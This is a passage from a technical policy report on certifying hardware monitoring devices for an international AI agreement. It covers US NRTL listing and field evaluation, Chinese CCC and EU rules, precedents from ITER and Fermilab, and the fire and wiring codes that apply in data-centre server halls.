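Factory visits check that production units match the sample the laboratory tested, because a maker could submit a sample with a good power supply and then build the rest with a cheaper one. The inspector compares a production unit with the laboratory's file, checks that the factory is using the accepted components, and looks at the final tests on the line. This also gives the host some assurance that the 200th tap matches the first.

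A state laboratory that makes sensitive instruments may not want an American inspector to arrive unannounced with a right to read its production records. The simplest remedy is to have a commercial factory assemble the taps from the laboratory's drawings. Under OSHA's guidelines, NRTLs should have procedures for travel restrictions caused by war or military activity, but the guidelines do not exempt the factory from inspection. If relations between the two states collapse, the parties may lose the supply of new taps long before they lose the installed ones.

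A factory could build a small order of 200 taps in a few weeks and then close the line. The laboratory may suspend its visits while there is no production or stock, but it must restart them when the line reopens. Building all the spares in the original run is easier than reopening the listing for ten replacements three years later.

The listing also gives the US government a way to learn of problems with the device. A laboratory that suspends a certification because of a safety hazard must tell OSHA immediately. Anyone may also complain about a certified product, first to the laboratory and then to OSHA. An operator could use this procedure to try to delay a monitoring scheme, although OSHA can dismiss a complaint that has no substance.

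The mark may not show which standard the tap met. The 2019 guidelines require a name or code for the standard next to the mark. Stakeholders objected to the cost of new moulds and labels, and OSHA (2020) stopped citing laboratories for leaving out the name or code. The parties should check the standard and edition in the laboratory's records.

NRTLs must also inspect products in the field to check that manufacturers are using the NRTLs' marks properly. The treaty's access rules should therefore cover requests from laboratory engineers to inspect a tap in service.

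### Field evaluation under NFPA 790 and 791

Field evaluation suits equipment that a maker builds once or imports specially. It is governed by two National Fire Protection Association documents, NFPA 790, which sets out the competence a third-party evaluation body needs, and NFPA 791, which recommends a procedure for examining unlabelled equipment. SGS's *Safety Meets Customization* (2025), from a testing company that sells this service, describes field evaluation as a one-time assessment of a single piece of equipment at a specific site, which does not cover other units from the same production line.

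To begin the evaluation, the engineer needs the circuit diagrams, the ratings, the parts list, the certificates for the main components and the proposed location. If the maker cannot supply the diagrams, the engineer has to work out the circuit from the device itself, which takes longer and means opening more of it.

The engineer then visually inspects the inside of the device, checking that the components suit their voltage and current, that the insulation and spacing are adequate, and that the maker has assembled the device soundly. Neither the host nor the monitoring party will want this done after the device is sealed, so it has to happen beforehand, with both parties present.

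The tests must leave the device fit for use. They would typically check the earth connection, test the insulation, and measure input current and temperature under load. A laboratory short-circuits transistors on spare samples, but the engineer cannot do this to the only unit. A field label is therefore based on less evidence about faults than a listing, and the difference is greatest for a tap connected directly to the mains.

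*A Closer Look at Field Evaluations & Labeling* (2019), by Intertek, another testing company, describes how the process ends. If the unit complies, the engineer attaches a label and issues a detailed report, with a copy to the AHJ. If it does not, the customer receives a list of the problems, corrects them and has the engineer return. A foreign maker should send a technician with tools and spare parts to the first visit, since a missing earth strap may take ten minutes to fit, while a return visit could delay approval by weeks.

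It is not entirely clear that a field label satisfies OSHA, though the testing companies' advertising might suggest that it does. The definition in section 1910.399 covers equipment that an NRTL has "otherwise determined to be safe", and it treats an installation as accepted if an NRTL has inspected it and found that it conforms to specified plans or codes. The 2013 letter also reads as if a field inspection by an NRTL would count. But OSHA's guidelines define a certified product as one whose factory the laboratory inspects, and some people in the trade regard field labels as a private service outside the NRTL programme. The wording of the rule favours the label if the evaluator is an NRTL, but an operator with a costly auditing cluster should still ask the local OSHA office before relying on it.

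### Unlisted equipment at a research laboratory

Physics laboratories face this problem constantly because much of their equipment is one of a kind. SLAC, a US Department of Energy laboratory in California run by Stanford University, sets out its rules in *Unlisted / Unlabeled Electrical Equipment Acquisition Requirements* (2025). Before new or modified electrical equipment is first switched on, it must be listed or labelled by an NRTL, field-evaluated, or inspected and approved by one of SLAC's own trained inspectors.

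Under the rules, staff should choose a listed product whenever that is feasible and may buy an unlisted one only if no listed product is available. If equipment is too complex for the in-house inspectors' training, an outside body must evaluate it. A three-rack auditing cluster with its own power distribution would very likely need outside evaluation, while in-house inspectors might be able to evaluate an unlisted sensor on a 12 V adapter.

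SLAC prefers the evaluation to happen before the maker ships the equipment, and arranges an on-site evaluation only if the maker cannot or will not arrange one. This order suits treaty devices because an evaluator could examine an open tap at the assembly plant, with both parties watching, and the monitoring party could then seal it. A private site's AHJ may still want the evaluator to finish the evaluation at the rack, because a field evaluation covers the location as well as the device.

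SLAC's electrical safety officer reviews the evaluator's report and must accept it before anyone switches the equipment on. The same rule applies when an outside firm modifies a listed product, for example to replace an obsolete part. If the monitoring party fitted a tamper sensor to a listed tap after delivery, SLAC would want a new field evaluation, so the sensor should be included in the design submitted to the NRTL.

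SLAC also accepts field evaluations from accredited bodies that are not NRTLs. OSHA told the New York official that it would not accept such evaluations. SLAC can probably do so because the Department of Energy enforces its own worker safety rules at its laboratories. A private operator should not copy this part of SLAC's practice.

The parties will sometimes want to run a device while a minor correction is outstanding, such as a missing label or an unfinished manual. An AHJ could agree to this conditionally, but should never do so for a defect in the insulation or the earth connection. The written acceptance should name the unit and the defect, restrict access to trained staff, and set a date on which the operator will disconnect the device if the defect has not been corrected. The monitoring party needs to know that date in advance so that it does not mistake a safety disconnection for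 an attempt to stop the monitoring.

### Two hundred taps at five sites

Suppose a treaty requires 200 identical taps, each with an external adapter, with 40 at each of five sites. Three sites belong to private companies in different states, one belongs to a state university and one is a federal laboratory. The parties could have an NRTL list the design or have engineers evaluate every unit in the field. The figures below assume that a field evaluation takes two hours per tap, including paperwork, and that the laboratory needs four samples of this design, as estimated earlier.

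| | Listing | Field evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that engineers examine before use | 4 samples, plus production checks | All 200 |
| Engineers' time at the data centres | None for the tap itself | 400 hours, or 10 working days per site |
| Fault tests | Yes, on samples | Very limited |
| Factory visits | One before shipment, then two to four a year during production | None |
| A design defect | The maker corrects the design once, before production | The maker corrects up to 200 units, with return visits |
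| A spare tap | Ready to install if it comes from the listed run | Needs its own evaluation |
| A tap that moves to another site | Keeps its listing | Needs a new evaluation |
| Acceptance across the five sites | One certificate, which states must accept where their rules match the federal ones | Up to five AHJs to persuade |

Laboratories usually quote for each job, so dollar figures would be guesses, but the costs can be compared as ratios. If one full certification costs as much as three field evaluations, 200 evaluations at full price would cost as much as 67 certifications. Buyers would expect a discount on identical units, however. If the evaluator charges full price only for the first tap at each site and a tenth of that for each of the other 195, the total falls to the price of 24.5 evaluations, or about eight certifications. Even with that discount, the two options would cost the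 same only if one certification cost nearly 25 times as much as one field evaluation. Factory visits add to the cost of listing, but a short production run limits their number.

Repairs strengthen the case for listing. If 5% of the taps failed each year, the sites would need ten replacements a year. A listed spare could go into service as soon as both parties had witnessed the exchange. An unlisted spare would have to wait for an engineer to evaluate it, and the monitoring party would see nothing on that link in the meantime. Evaluating spares in advance would not fully solve this, because each label would cover only the location for which the spare was evaluated.

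Field evaluation can start as soon as the first tap exists. The parties could place two taps at each site under field evaluation while the NRTL works on the listing. These ten units would show whether the taps overheat in real racks and whether the AHJs have unforeseen objections. If the design changes during certification, the parties should replace the pilot units with listed ones, since the old labels would not cover the new design.

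If each tap consisted of three separately designed devices, listing would mean three certifications, while field evaluation would mean 600 examinations.

### Choosing a route

| Situation | Route to use | What the operator should have on file | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial tap that an NRTL already lists, without changes | Existing listing | Directory entry, instructions, standard and edition | The monitoring party did not design it |
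| Dozens or hundreds of identical treaty taps | New listing | The same, plus the date of the last factory visit | Needs factory access and cannot be quick |
| Pilot taps before the listing is complete | Field evaluation by an NRTL | Report and label for each unit | Covers one unit at one site |
| A single auditing cluster | Field evaluation by an NRTL, with listed servers and power supplies inside | Report, circuit diagrams, the AHJ's written acceptance | OSHA's view of field labels is not fully settled |
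| A one-off device for one operator that no NRTL will evaluate | Custom-made exemption | The maker's test data, ideally with an independent witness | The operator relies on its rival's tests |
| A kind of equipment that no NRTL handles, possibly an 800 V filter | Inspection by a federal agency or a local authority that enforces the electrical code | Inspection report and evidence that no NRTL covers the kind | Closes once an NRTL takes up the work |
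| A device with only a foreign certificate | New listing, using a CB report if there is one | As for a new listing | The foreign certificate alone does not count |
| A listed device that someone has modified on site | Field evaluation of the modified unit, or a return to the listed design | Description of the change, report and label | The original mark no longer describes the device |
| An unlisted device at a federal laboratory | The laboratory's own inspection if the device is simple, otherwise field evaluation | The safety officer's acceptance | Other sites need not accept it |

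## Getting approval in China, the European Union and several countries at once

An American listing has no legal force in Shanghai or Frankfurt. An agreement between the United States and China would probably put the same model of tap into data centres in both countries, and other states might join later. If the parties do not share test results, laboratories in each country will overheat and short-circuit their own samples and learn much the same things.

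### Sharing test results through the CB Scheme

The usual way to share test results is the CB Scheme, run by IECEE, the IEC's system for certifying electrical equipment. A recognised laboratory tests samples against an IEC standard and completes a set report form, which covers the standard clause by clause and records the critical components, the measurements and the outcome of each fault test. A national certification body then issues a CB test certificate, which identifies the applicant, the factories, the model and its ratings, the edition of the standard, and the report. The certificate is short and of little use without the report.

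To get the device approved in another country, the maker gives both documents to a certification body there, with an application and, if the body asks for one, a sample. The body checks that the tests covered its *national differences*, the points where its country's requirements differ from the IEC text, such as mains voltage or the language of warnings. The maker can ask the original laboratory to test for several countries' differences at once. This makes sense for a treaty device because the laboratory then does the destructive tests only once.

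Certification bodies accept each other's work because they inspect one another. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, counts 52 member bodies and about 276 laboratories in the scheme, and teams from other members audit each applicant on site. Members must also declare how their national standards differ from the IEC's. IECEE bases the published differences solely on what members and other sources report, according to its page for the measuring-instrument standard, *IEC 61010-1:2010* (2010), so they are only as reliable as those reports. Only members can see the detailed list, according to IECEE's *Frequently asked questions*, and some certificates never appear in the public database. Treaty negotiators would therefore need a member laboratory to obtain the list for them, and a host should confirm a certificate with the body that issued it.

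The scheme gives no legal approval by itself. The certificate gives access to a market only where regulators and buyers accept it, as IECEE (2019) acknowledges in its brochure. Eurofins, another testing company, also notes in *IECEE CB Certification scheme* (2019) that the certificate is based on tests of a product type, without continuing factory inspection.

In the United States, an NRTL can fill that gap by adding its own factory visits. OSHA's archived page *Underwriters Laboratories Inc. (UL)* lists UL's permission to accept evaluations from bodies in the CB Scheme, and Eurofins' *NRTL Standards* lists the same permission for Eurofins. The NRTL remains responsible for the certification.

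### Compulsory certification in China

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) runs a certification scheme, known as CCC, that is compulsory for products in an official catalogue. Under the basic regulation, SAMR's *强制性产品认证管理规定* (2022), a listed product must have a certificate and carry the mark before anyone ships it from the factory, sells it, imports it or uses it in other business activities. The rule on business use could apply to a data-centre operator that plugs in a listed device without the mark, even if nobody bought or sold it.

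The maker therefore has to find out whether the catalogue covers the device. The 2023 version, which SAMR issued with its *市场监管总局关于发布强制性产品认证目录描述与界定表的公告* (2023), has 96 products in 16 categories. Servers and external power adapters have long been among them, but a network tap has no obvious entry. The maker should ask for a written classification, and ask again before each new production run because the catalogue can change. In June 2018 the regulators removed 24 products, including wireless network equipment, according to UL Japan's *CCC認証から除外される品目、および自己宣言方式が選択できる品目が発表されました* (2018).

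China's safety standard for computing equipment is GB 4943.1, the Chinese version of IEC 62368-1. The 2022 edition, which became mandatory in August 2023, follows the 2018 IEC text with changes. This complicates the earlier advice to name the fourth edition in a treaty, because a tap designed only for that edition might miss a Chinese requirement. The laboratory should assess the tap against both the fourth edition and GB 4943.1 from the start.

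Of the Chinese changes, the altitude requirement is the most likely to affect the design. Thin air insulates less well, so the Chinese standard requires wider gaps between live parts in equipment for sites up to 5,000 metres, unless the maker restricts the equipment to 2,000 metres and labels it accordingly. A 12 V tap can meet this requirement with little difficulty, but a mains-powered tap might need a new circuit board before the parties could install it in Tibet.

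Only laboratories and certification bodies designated by the Chinese authorities may carry out the compulsory assessment. The applicant sends samples to a designated laboratory for safety and electromagnetic tests. Inspectors also visit the factory and make much the same checks as an American laboratory's inspectors would. The rules for the product group and the factory's record determine whether they visit before the certificate is issued or only afterwards. An American contractor that builds taps for a Chinese site would have to let these inspectors into its factory.

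Some low-power equipment does not need the certificate. According to UL Japan, rules that took effect in October 2018 let makers of certain computing and audio-video equipment declare conformity themselves and choose their own laboratory. The equipment must run on 5 V direct current or less, use under 15 W and have no battery-charging function. A small sensor might qualify if it belongs to a listed product group, but the 40 W, 12 V tap would not.

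### Would a treaty device be exempt in China?

The exemptions are narrower than a diplomat might expect. SAMR's *市场监管总局关于明确免予办理强制性产品认证工作要求的通知* (2019) sets out six grounds:

- products and samples for research, testing or certification
- parts and products for repairs that directly serve an end user
- equipment and parts for a factory production line
- products for commercial display that nobody will sell
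- parts that importers will build into machines made entirely for export
- other special uses

The list of exemptions has no separate entry for equipment of an international organisation or for goods passed between governments. The research exemption covers only study of the product itself, not equipment that scientists use to study something else. It could cover a few pilot taps that engineers import to test the taps themselves, but not two hundred taps that will monitor a data centre for years.

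The consultancy Dezan Shira's *Which products are exempted from China Compulsory Certification (CCC)?* reports that gifts between governments are exempt automatically. This exemption would suit a monitoring device badly, because the monitoring party would want to keep ownership of it. The monitoring party could give the device to the host and keep a treaty right to seal and inspect it, but the host's lawyers could then argue that the host may open its own property. Any exemption for articles that an international body's office in China imports for its own use would also fit badly, because the device would sit in a company's server hall.

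The category of other special uses is the most promising, and local market regulators decide these requests at their discretion. In Shanghai's Pudong district, the regulator that reviews applications also follows up on how companies use exempt products (上海市浦东新区市场监督管理局, *上海市浦东新区免予办理强制性产品认证若干规定实施细则*, 2024). Leaving the decision to local offices would be risky, because one district could admit a tap that another refused. An instruction from SAMR that names the treaty and the device would be safer. Even then, the exemption would remove only the need for a certificate, and the operator would still need evidence that the tap is safe.

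### The manufacturer's declaration in Europe

In the European Union, a manufacturer can sell ordinary computing equipment without prior approval from officials or an outside laboratory. The manufacturer assesses the device against every law that applies, compiles a technical file, signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. National authorities can later demand the file and order an unsafe product off the market. A manufacturer outside the Union also needs an importer or representative inside it who can provide the documents.

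Two EU directives apply to most monitoring equipment. The Low Voltage Directive covers the safety of equipment rated from 50 to 1,000 V alternating current or from 75 to 1,500 V direct current. The 12 V tap falls below that range, but its mains adapter falls within it. So does a power-line filter for an 800 V rack. The filter's maker could therefore sign a declaration of conformity even though IEC 62368-1 does not apply at that voltage, but would have to justify the design by other means. The Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive applies at any voltage, so it covers the tap. It limits the interference a device produces and requires the device to tolerate a reasonable amount from its surroundings.

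If the maker follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the device meets the corresponding legal requirements. The list may not yet include the newest edition of a standard, so the maker should check it before relying on the fourth edition of IEC 62368-1.

These laws generally apply to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. A monitoring party that brought in its own taps could argue that it was not supplying them commercially. Winning that argument would gain it little, because EU workplace law separately requires employers to provide safe work equipment, and the operator would still want the technical file.

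A CE mark is given less credence in the United States because it can be based solely on the manufacturer's own declaration. Berkeley Lab's *Electrical Equipment Safety Program* (2018), which applies at a US Department of Energy laboratory, does not treat it as equal to an NRTL listing. The laboratory's inspectors examine CE-marked equipment before staff use it, although the programme's manager may allow up to 120 days of conditional use after a short visual check. The inspectors rank a plug-in device at 208 to 240 V as a medium risk and one at 120 V as a low risk. Equipment that runs on less than 50 V from an adapter needs no inspection if an NRTL has listed the adapter. That exemption would cover the 12 V tap, but OSHA's rules contain no such general exemption for a private data centre.

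### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which includes a tap. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. From then, a maker must assess cybersecurity risks, ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, list its software components and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of normally at least five years. Products that reach the market before that date must meet the main requirements only if someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duties cover them too.

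Cankaya prefers taps with fixed circuits and no software. Such taps have fewer weaknesses, but any that remain are harder to correct because a fixed circuit cannot be patched. The maker would have to replace the taps, and both parties would have to authenticate and certify the replacements.

The reporting rules are the harder problem for a treaty. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, both to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If the tap were in a European data centre, the maker could have to describe the weakness to the host's agencies before the monitoring party had replaced any units.

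The Act excludes products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence. A purpose-built treaty tap could arguably qualify, unlike an ordinary commercial tap. This is uncertain because the tap would monitor civilian companies, and regulators could decide that enforcing an AI agreement is a different purpose from national security. The Act also protects information whose disclosure would harm the essential security interests of EU member states, but this does not help a foreign monitoring party.

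Neither the Low Voltage Directive nor the Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive lists an exclusion for national-security equipment, but the Radio Equipment Directive excludes radio equipment used only for public security, defence or state security. MIRI's radio jammers would probably need that exclusion, because a device built to disrupt radio reception can hardly meet a directive meant to prevent harmful interference.

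### How ITER accepts its members' equipment

International science projects already install equipment from foreign governments under strict local safety law. The largest is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members, including China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, supply many of the reactor's components from their own industries.

For electrical equipment the project ranks its rules, and ITER's *Electrical Design Handbook Part 3* tells engineers which one to follow when they conflict:

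1. the codes in ITER's preliminary safety report
2. French rules on nuclear and personal safety, fire, electrical installation and buildings
3. European directives
4. ITER's own specifications and supply agreements
5. IEC standards

The international standards rank last, so a supplier whose design meets an IEC standard but breaches a French fire rule has to change the design. ITER has legal privileges as an international organisation, but its members agreed in its founding agreement that it would observe French law on health, safety and nuclear licensing.

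The obligation can reach a supplier through the procurement agreement. For example, the United States agreed to provide a reflectometer, which bounces radio waves off the hot gas in the reactor to measure its density. ITER's *Annex A to Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01*, which sets out the management requirements, lists a 1984 French order on quality at nuclear installations as an applicable document. The American project office therefore knew of the French quality rules from the agreement, before the instrument reached the site.

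ITER allows more variety in materials. *ITER's Experience* (Lee, Barabash and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppliers of magnet steel may use American, European or other members' standards. Pressure tests still follow the European directive. *Plant Control Design Handbook* (Journeaux, 2011) sets common standards for instruments and control systems in every supply agreement that includes them, so that staff can connect and maintain them all and buy spare parts in quantity. Treaty taps would also benefit from common standards. If the American and Chinese designs use the same 12 V adapter and fibre connector, an operator needs to qualify only one adapter.

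### Equivalence at Fermilab

Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory near Chicago, instead compares a foreign code with the American one and accepts equipment built to the foreign code if it is equally safe. Chapter 2110 of its safety manual has covered this process since at least December 2022. *Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), Far Detector Technical Design Report, Volume III* (2020), a plan for a neutrino experiment with many foreign partners, reports that the reviews Fermilab had already completed included one for CE-marked electrical equipment built to IEC 61010-1.

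Pressure vessels proved much harder. Federal worker-safety rules for Department of Energy sites name particular American codes for them, and those codes have no explicit procedure for accepting an equivalent, as *10 CFR 851 Pressure Systems Variance* (Doubnik and Kokoska, 2024) explains. Fermilab stopped buying pressure equipment built to foreign codes on 19 October 2022. It submitted six versions of a request for an exception between December 2022 and January 2024, and the department approved it on 22 May 2024, 19 months after purchases had stopped.

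*10CFR851 Pressure Variance* (Angelos, 2024) sets out the procedure that the department approved. Specialists compare the two codes on seven points, from materials and design to testing, inspection and certification. If a difference reduces safety, they look for a compensatory measure, such as an extra leak test, a lower pressure rating or a location where nobody works. If no measure is feasible, Fermilab rejects the equipment. Fermilab reviews each comparison at least every three years.

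The exception covers codes from the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and India, but not China, so the model has not been tested on the hardest case for an AI treaty. The approval was also tied to the contractor running the laboratory. When a new contractor was due to take over in January 2025, the department had to approve a substantively identical request again. It required the contractor to tell affected workers about the exception and their right to ask for a conference. A host that wanted to hide a monitoring device from its own staff would struggle to meet a similar condition.

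An electrical equivalence review should be easier, because American electrical codes already let officials use their judgement. The *Electrical Code Equivalency Procedure* of Jefferson Lab, an accelerator laboratory in Virginia, allows an alternative method when following the code would add hazards or be infeasible, provided the alternative is equally safe. For a tap in a commercial data centre, an equivalence review can guide the designers and persuade the local official, but an NRTL still has to certify the device.

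### One tap, two directions

Suppose an American factory builds the 40 W tap for a site near Shanghai. Before the design is final, the maker asks a laboratory in the CB Scheme to test it against the 2018 and 2023 editions of IEC 62368-1, with the American and Chinese differences. The operator buys adapters in China that already carry the CCC mark, so the imported tap contains no mains circuit. The maker then obtains a written classification of the tap itself. If the tap is not in the CCC catalogue, the operator keeps the CB report as its main safety evidence. Otherwise, a designated Chinese laboratory reviews the report, examines a sample and repeats any tests it does not accept, and Chinese inspectors visit the factory.

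For a Chinese-built tap at a site in Texas, the maker starts with a similar report from a laboratory in the CB scheme. An NRTL with permission to use CB evaluations builds on that report and sends its own inspectors to the factory in China. The operator uses an adapter that an NRTL has listed. If no NRTL will accept the Chinese laboratory's results, an NRTL must repeat the tests or watch them being done.

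| Evidence | American tap for China | Chinese tap for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, insulation and fault tests | Reusable if the designated laboratory accepts the CB report | Reusable if the NRTL accepts the CB report |
| National differences | Reusable if the CB report covers them | Reusable if the CB report covers them |
| Electromagnetic tests | Probably repeated in China if the tap is in the catalogue | Depends on who controls the laboratory |
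| Factory inspection | Chinese inspectors carry out their own | NRTL carries out its own |
| Power adapter | Operator buys a CCC-marked one locally | Operator buys an NRTL-listed one locally |
| Mark or certificate | American listing does not transfer | CCC mark does not transfer |

The entry on electromagnetic tests reflects American policy as well as engineering. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission began withdrawing recognition from test laboratories it considers controlled by the Chinese government, so a laboratory in a third country would be safer for both sets of tests.

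Reusing a test report saves test units as well as time. The earlier planning estimate was four units for a tap with an external adapter and seven for one with a mains connection, so full testing in both countries would use eight or fourteen. If the receiving laboratory accepts the report and asks for only one unit to examine, the totals fall to five or eight.

Shipping may take more time than is saved by doing fewer tests. In their risk list, DUNE's planners put the chance of import, export or visa problems above 25%, even after precautions and with friendly governments and universities as partners. They expected such problems to cause a delay of two to six months.

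### What a treaty annex could settle

A technical annex could remove much of the uncertainty before anyone builds a tap. It should name each standard with its edition and national versions. For the tap, it should list the 2023 edition of IEC 62368-1, the American fourth edition and GB 4943.1-2022, and say which requirement applies where they differ. ITER's ranking is a sensible model, with the host's fire and worker-safety law first, the treaty's specifications next and the IEC text last. The monitoring party may worry that a host could invent a safety rule to block a device, so the annex could list the host's rules in force on the date of signature and require notice and a technical reason for any later addition.

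The annex could also list laboratories that both sides accept, including at least two in third countries in case one loses its accreditation or comes under political pressure. Each party would agree that its own laboratories will use the listed laboratories' results without repeating the tests, unless a report is incomplete or a sample does not match. China's certification regulation encourages international mutual recognition on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, and SAMR could build on this. In the United States, an executive promise alone would not turn a foreign laboratory into an NRTL. The simplest course is to choose laboratories that already hold American recognition and take part in the CB Scheme, and to ask SAMR to accept their reports.

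An American and a Chinese inspector could visit the same factory on the same day, inspect the same production units and each write a report for their own authority. The parties would have to agree in advance on visas, how much notice to give and which drawings the inspectors may copy. OSHA requires unannounced visits, so the NRTL would also need the right to visit at other times.

For European sites, the annex should state whether the parties regard the devices as national-security products under the Cyber Resilience Act. The EU would have to agree with that classification. If it doesn't, the parties need a procedure for telling the monitoring party and the European agencies about a weakness in the devices at the same time.

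The parties should review the list at least every three years, as Fermilab does, and whenever one of the named standards changes. Approvals should attach to the device and the site. If they attach to the operating company, selling a data centre could force the parties to seek every approval again while the taps are running.

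## Checking the device against the fire and wiring rules of a server hall

A laboratory tests a tap on its own, so the certificate does not cover problems that arise from installing it in a server hall. Its cables may pass through a fire wall, its battery adds fuel to the room, and a metal enclosure around the racks may keep sprinkler water from reaching a fire. In the United States, NFPA 75 (fire protection) and Article 645 of the National Electrical Code (computer room wiring) deal with most of these problems.

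### When NFPA 75 applies

NFPA 75 sets minimum requirements for protecting computing equipment, and the areas that hold it, from fire and the associated smoke, corrosion, heat and water. It was first published in 1962 and is revised about every four years. The standard becomes law only where a state or city adopts it, but UL Solutions notes that insurers also use it when they approve computer rooms. An operator in a city that has not adopted NFPA 75 may therefore still have to satisfy it, and the insurer's engineer would check compliance instead of the fire marshal.

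Even where the standard is law, its requirements depend on the room. NFPA (2026) contains the proposals received for the next edition, which reproduce much of the current text. The 2024 edition is applied on the basis of a documented risk assessment, which considers the safety of occupants and firefighters, the value of the equipment, the cost of an interruption and the strength of the local fire service. Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, which installs fire protection, wrote in one proposal that he had never worked on a data-centre project where anyone discussed the assessment. The operator should find out whether one exists before the first monitoring device arrives, because the AHJ may ask how the device changes it.

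An operator can depart from the detailed rules by showing that other measures protect the room equally well. The committee's revisions for the 2024 edition (NFPA, 2023) list the participants in such a design: the owner, a licensed designer with experience of computer rooms, insurers, the emergency services and the AHJ. The AHJ makes the final decision and may call for an independent reviewer. A shielded enclosure would probably have to be approved this way. The monitoring party is not on the list, so the treaty should include it in the design process. Otherwise it may learn too late that the designers have moved a wall or added an opening.

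### What the 2024 edition requires

For the safety of the equipment itself, NFPA 75 relies mainly on UL 62368-1, so a listed tap already meets most of the standard's product requirements. If the tap has a built-in battery, the listing must cover the battery, and the operator must install and run the tap according to the listing and the manufacturer's instructions. Nobody can later add a battery to a listed tap to give the monitoring party longer backup.

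Larger lithium-ion batteries, such as those in an uninterruptible power supply, come under the general fire code and NFPA 855, the standard for energy storage. If the operator installs detectors for the vapour that a lithium-ion cell releases before it overheats uncontrollably, those detectors must be listed or approved. The committee warns in its notes that ordinary flammable-gas alarms react too late, because the first vapour may be only a few parts per million or billion. The vapour detector has to be on or near the battery rack.

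The 2024 edition also introduces rules for immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a tank of insulating liquid. The liquid must be noncombustible or have a flash point of at least 135°C. A system whose coolant stays liquid throughout must have a lid or access point, use closed piping, and be listed or approved. The edition has no rules yet for systems in which the coolant boils. A sensor the monitoring party puts in a tank becomes part of the cooling system, so the tank's maker should include it in the listing.

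Smoke detection must cover the ceiling, the space under a raised floor if it contains cables, the space above the ceiling if air returns through it, and the exhaust air from any enclosed aisle. Signal cables in the air space under a raised floor must be listed. Once a cable no longer connects to equipment, the operator must remove the accessible part unless it has a tag with the date, the planned date of use and the purpose. This rule would apply to thousands of tap cables if a treaty lapsed and the parties hoped to revive it.

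The operator must check how any new partition, new layout or change to the air handling affects the fire systems, and submit the modifications to the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ). A 40 W tap in an empty rack slot should raise few questions, but an enclosure around eight racks requires the whole procedure.

### Proposals for the next edition

The committee may accept, reword or reject any of these proposals. They matter now because a treaty device would probably still be in service when the next edition takes effect.

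| Proposal | Who made it | Effect on monitoring devices |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the standard to every computer room above 1,000 square feet (93 m²), every room that draws 500 kW, and every room with a 30 kW rack | Lee Kaiser, ORR Protection Systems | A small room for an auditing cluster could come within the standard because of a single powerful rack |
| Require a gas fire-suppression system in rooms with two or more racks of at least 50 kW | Lee Kaiser | An enclosure would have to let the gas reach the racks |
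| Limit lithium batteries inside equipment to 25 grams LCE, a measure of lithium content, which the proposer compares to a laptop battery | Richard Kluge, NEBScore | An hour's backup for the 40 W tap (40 Wh) should fit; a day's backup (960 Wh) would not |
| Have a design professional assess every change to a room and report to the AHJ | Kelly Nicolello, UL Solutions | More paperwork whenever the parties move or add a device |
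| Require a cybersecurity risk assessment for all equipment that can connect to a network, with a yearly review of who can log in | Joshua Griffith, US Army Corps of Engineers | The monitoring party might have to name the people who have access to its taps |
| Replace the detailed rules on adding aisle enclosures to existing rooms with a reference to the fire-protection chapter | Charles Macaulay, Microsoft | Little change, since the main requirements would remain |

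The cybersecurity proposal would be the hardest to reconcile with a treaty. It would have the AHJ keep access logs for equipment that supports remote access, so a city official could hold records of when a foreign government contacted its monitoring devices. Every data centre would have to meet the minimum security level, because only facilities with no networkable equipment and no loadable software would be exempt. The parties could avoid much of the problem by building taps that send hashes out and accept no remote login.

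Nicolello also asked the committee to form a working group on modern data centres, including 800 V direct-current power. She warned that waiting for a later edition would leave a significant gap in safety.

### Article 645 and equipment from outside

Article 645 is optional. It lets an operator use simpler wiring methods in a computer room, especially under a raised floor, in exchange for meeting certain conditions. Johnston (2022), in *Requirements for Dedicated IT Rooms*, summarises them:

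- a means of disconnecting the power
- a separate heating, ventilation and air-conditioning system for the room
- listed computing and communications equipment
- access only for the people who operate and maintain the equipment
- fire-resistant construction between the room and other parts of the building
- only equipment and wiring associated with the operation of the room

If the room fails any condition, the ordinary wiring rules apply throughout. The 2026 edition of the code moved the list of conditions from section 645.4 to 645.5, according to a proposal to update the references in NFPA 75, so operators should work from the edition their city has adopted.

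The last condition does not depend on who owns the equipment. Taps, power sensors and filters should qualify, because they work on the room's own circuits and would have no purpose anywhere else. An auditing cluster is less certain to qualify. It is computing equipment, but it checks the room's work without taking part in it, so a strict official could call it a separate operation. The simplest solution is to give the cluster its own room, which the monitoring party may prefer anyway. Otherwise, the operator should get the AHJ's opinion in writing before installation.

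Two other conditions may cause more trouble. The first refers to listed equipment, so one unlisted tap could disqualify the whole room from the simpler wiring methods, even if the tap has passed a field evaluation. A pilot tap should go in a room that already follows the ordinary rules, unless the AHJ agrees in writing that a field label is enough. The second limits who may enter the room, and treaty inspectors might breach it. They would have a better claim to be there if they were trained to maintain the taps than if they only had a right to look around.

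Article 645 also requires the operator to connect the exposed metal parts of computing equipment to the earth conductor of its supply circuit, unless the equipment is double-insulated. Many rooms also have a signal reference grid, a copper mesh or similar structure under the floor that keeps the equipment at nearly the same voltage.

### Current sensors inside existing panels

The usual current sensor is a ring around a power cable, with thin wires leading to a meter. It is easiest to fit inside a distribution panel, where the cables are separate and accessible. But the laboratory that listed the panel tested it without the ring. The ring takes up space that the panel's cables need to bend and the breakers need to cool, and its thin wires may touch live metal. A badly closed ring can also fall across the busbars.

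Section 312.8 of the electrical code covers the use of this space. Officials generally read it as allowing power-monitoring equipment only if enough free space remains and either the panel's maker has identified the equipment as an accessory or a laboratory has listed it as a kit for this kind of panel. The operator should confirm the section number and wording in the local edition.

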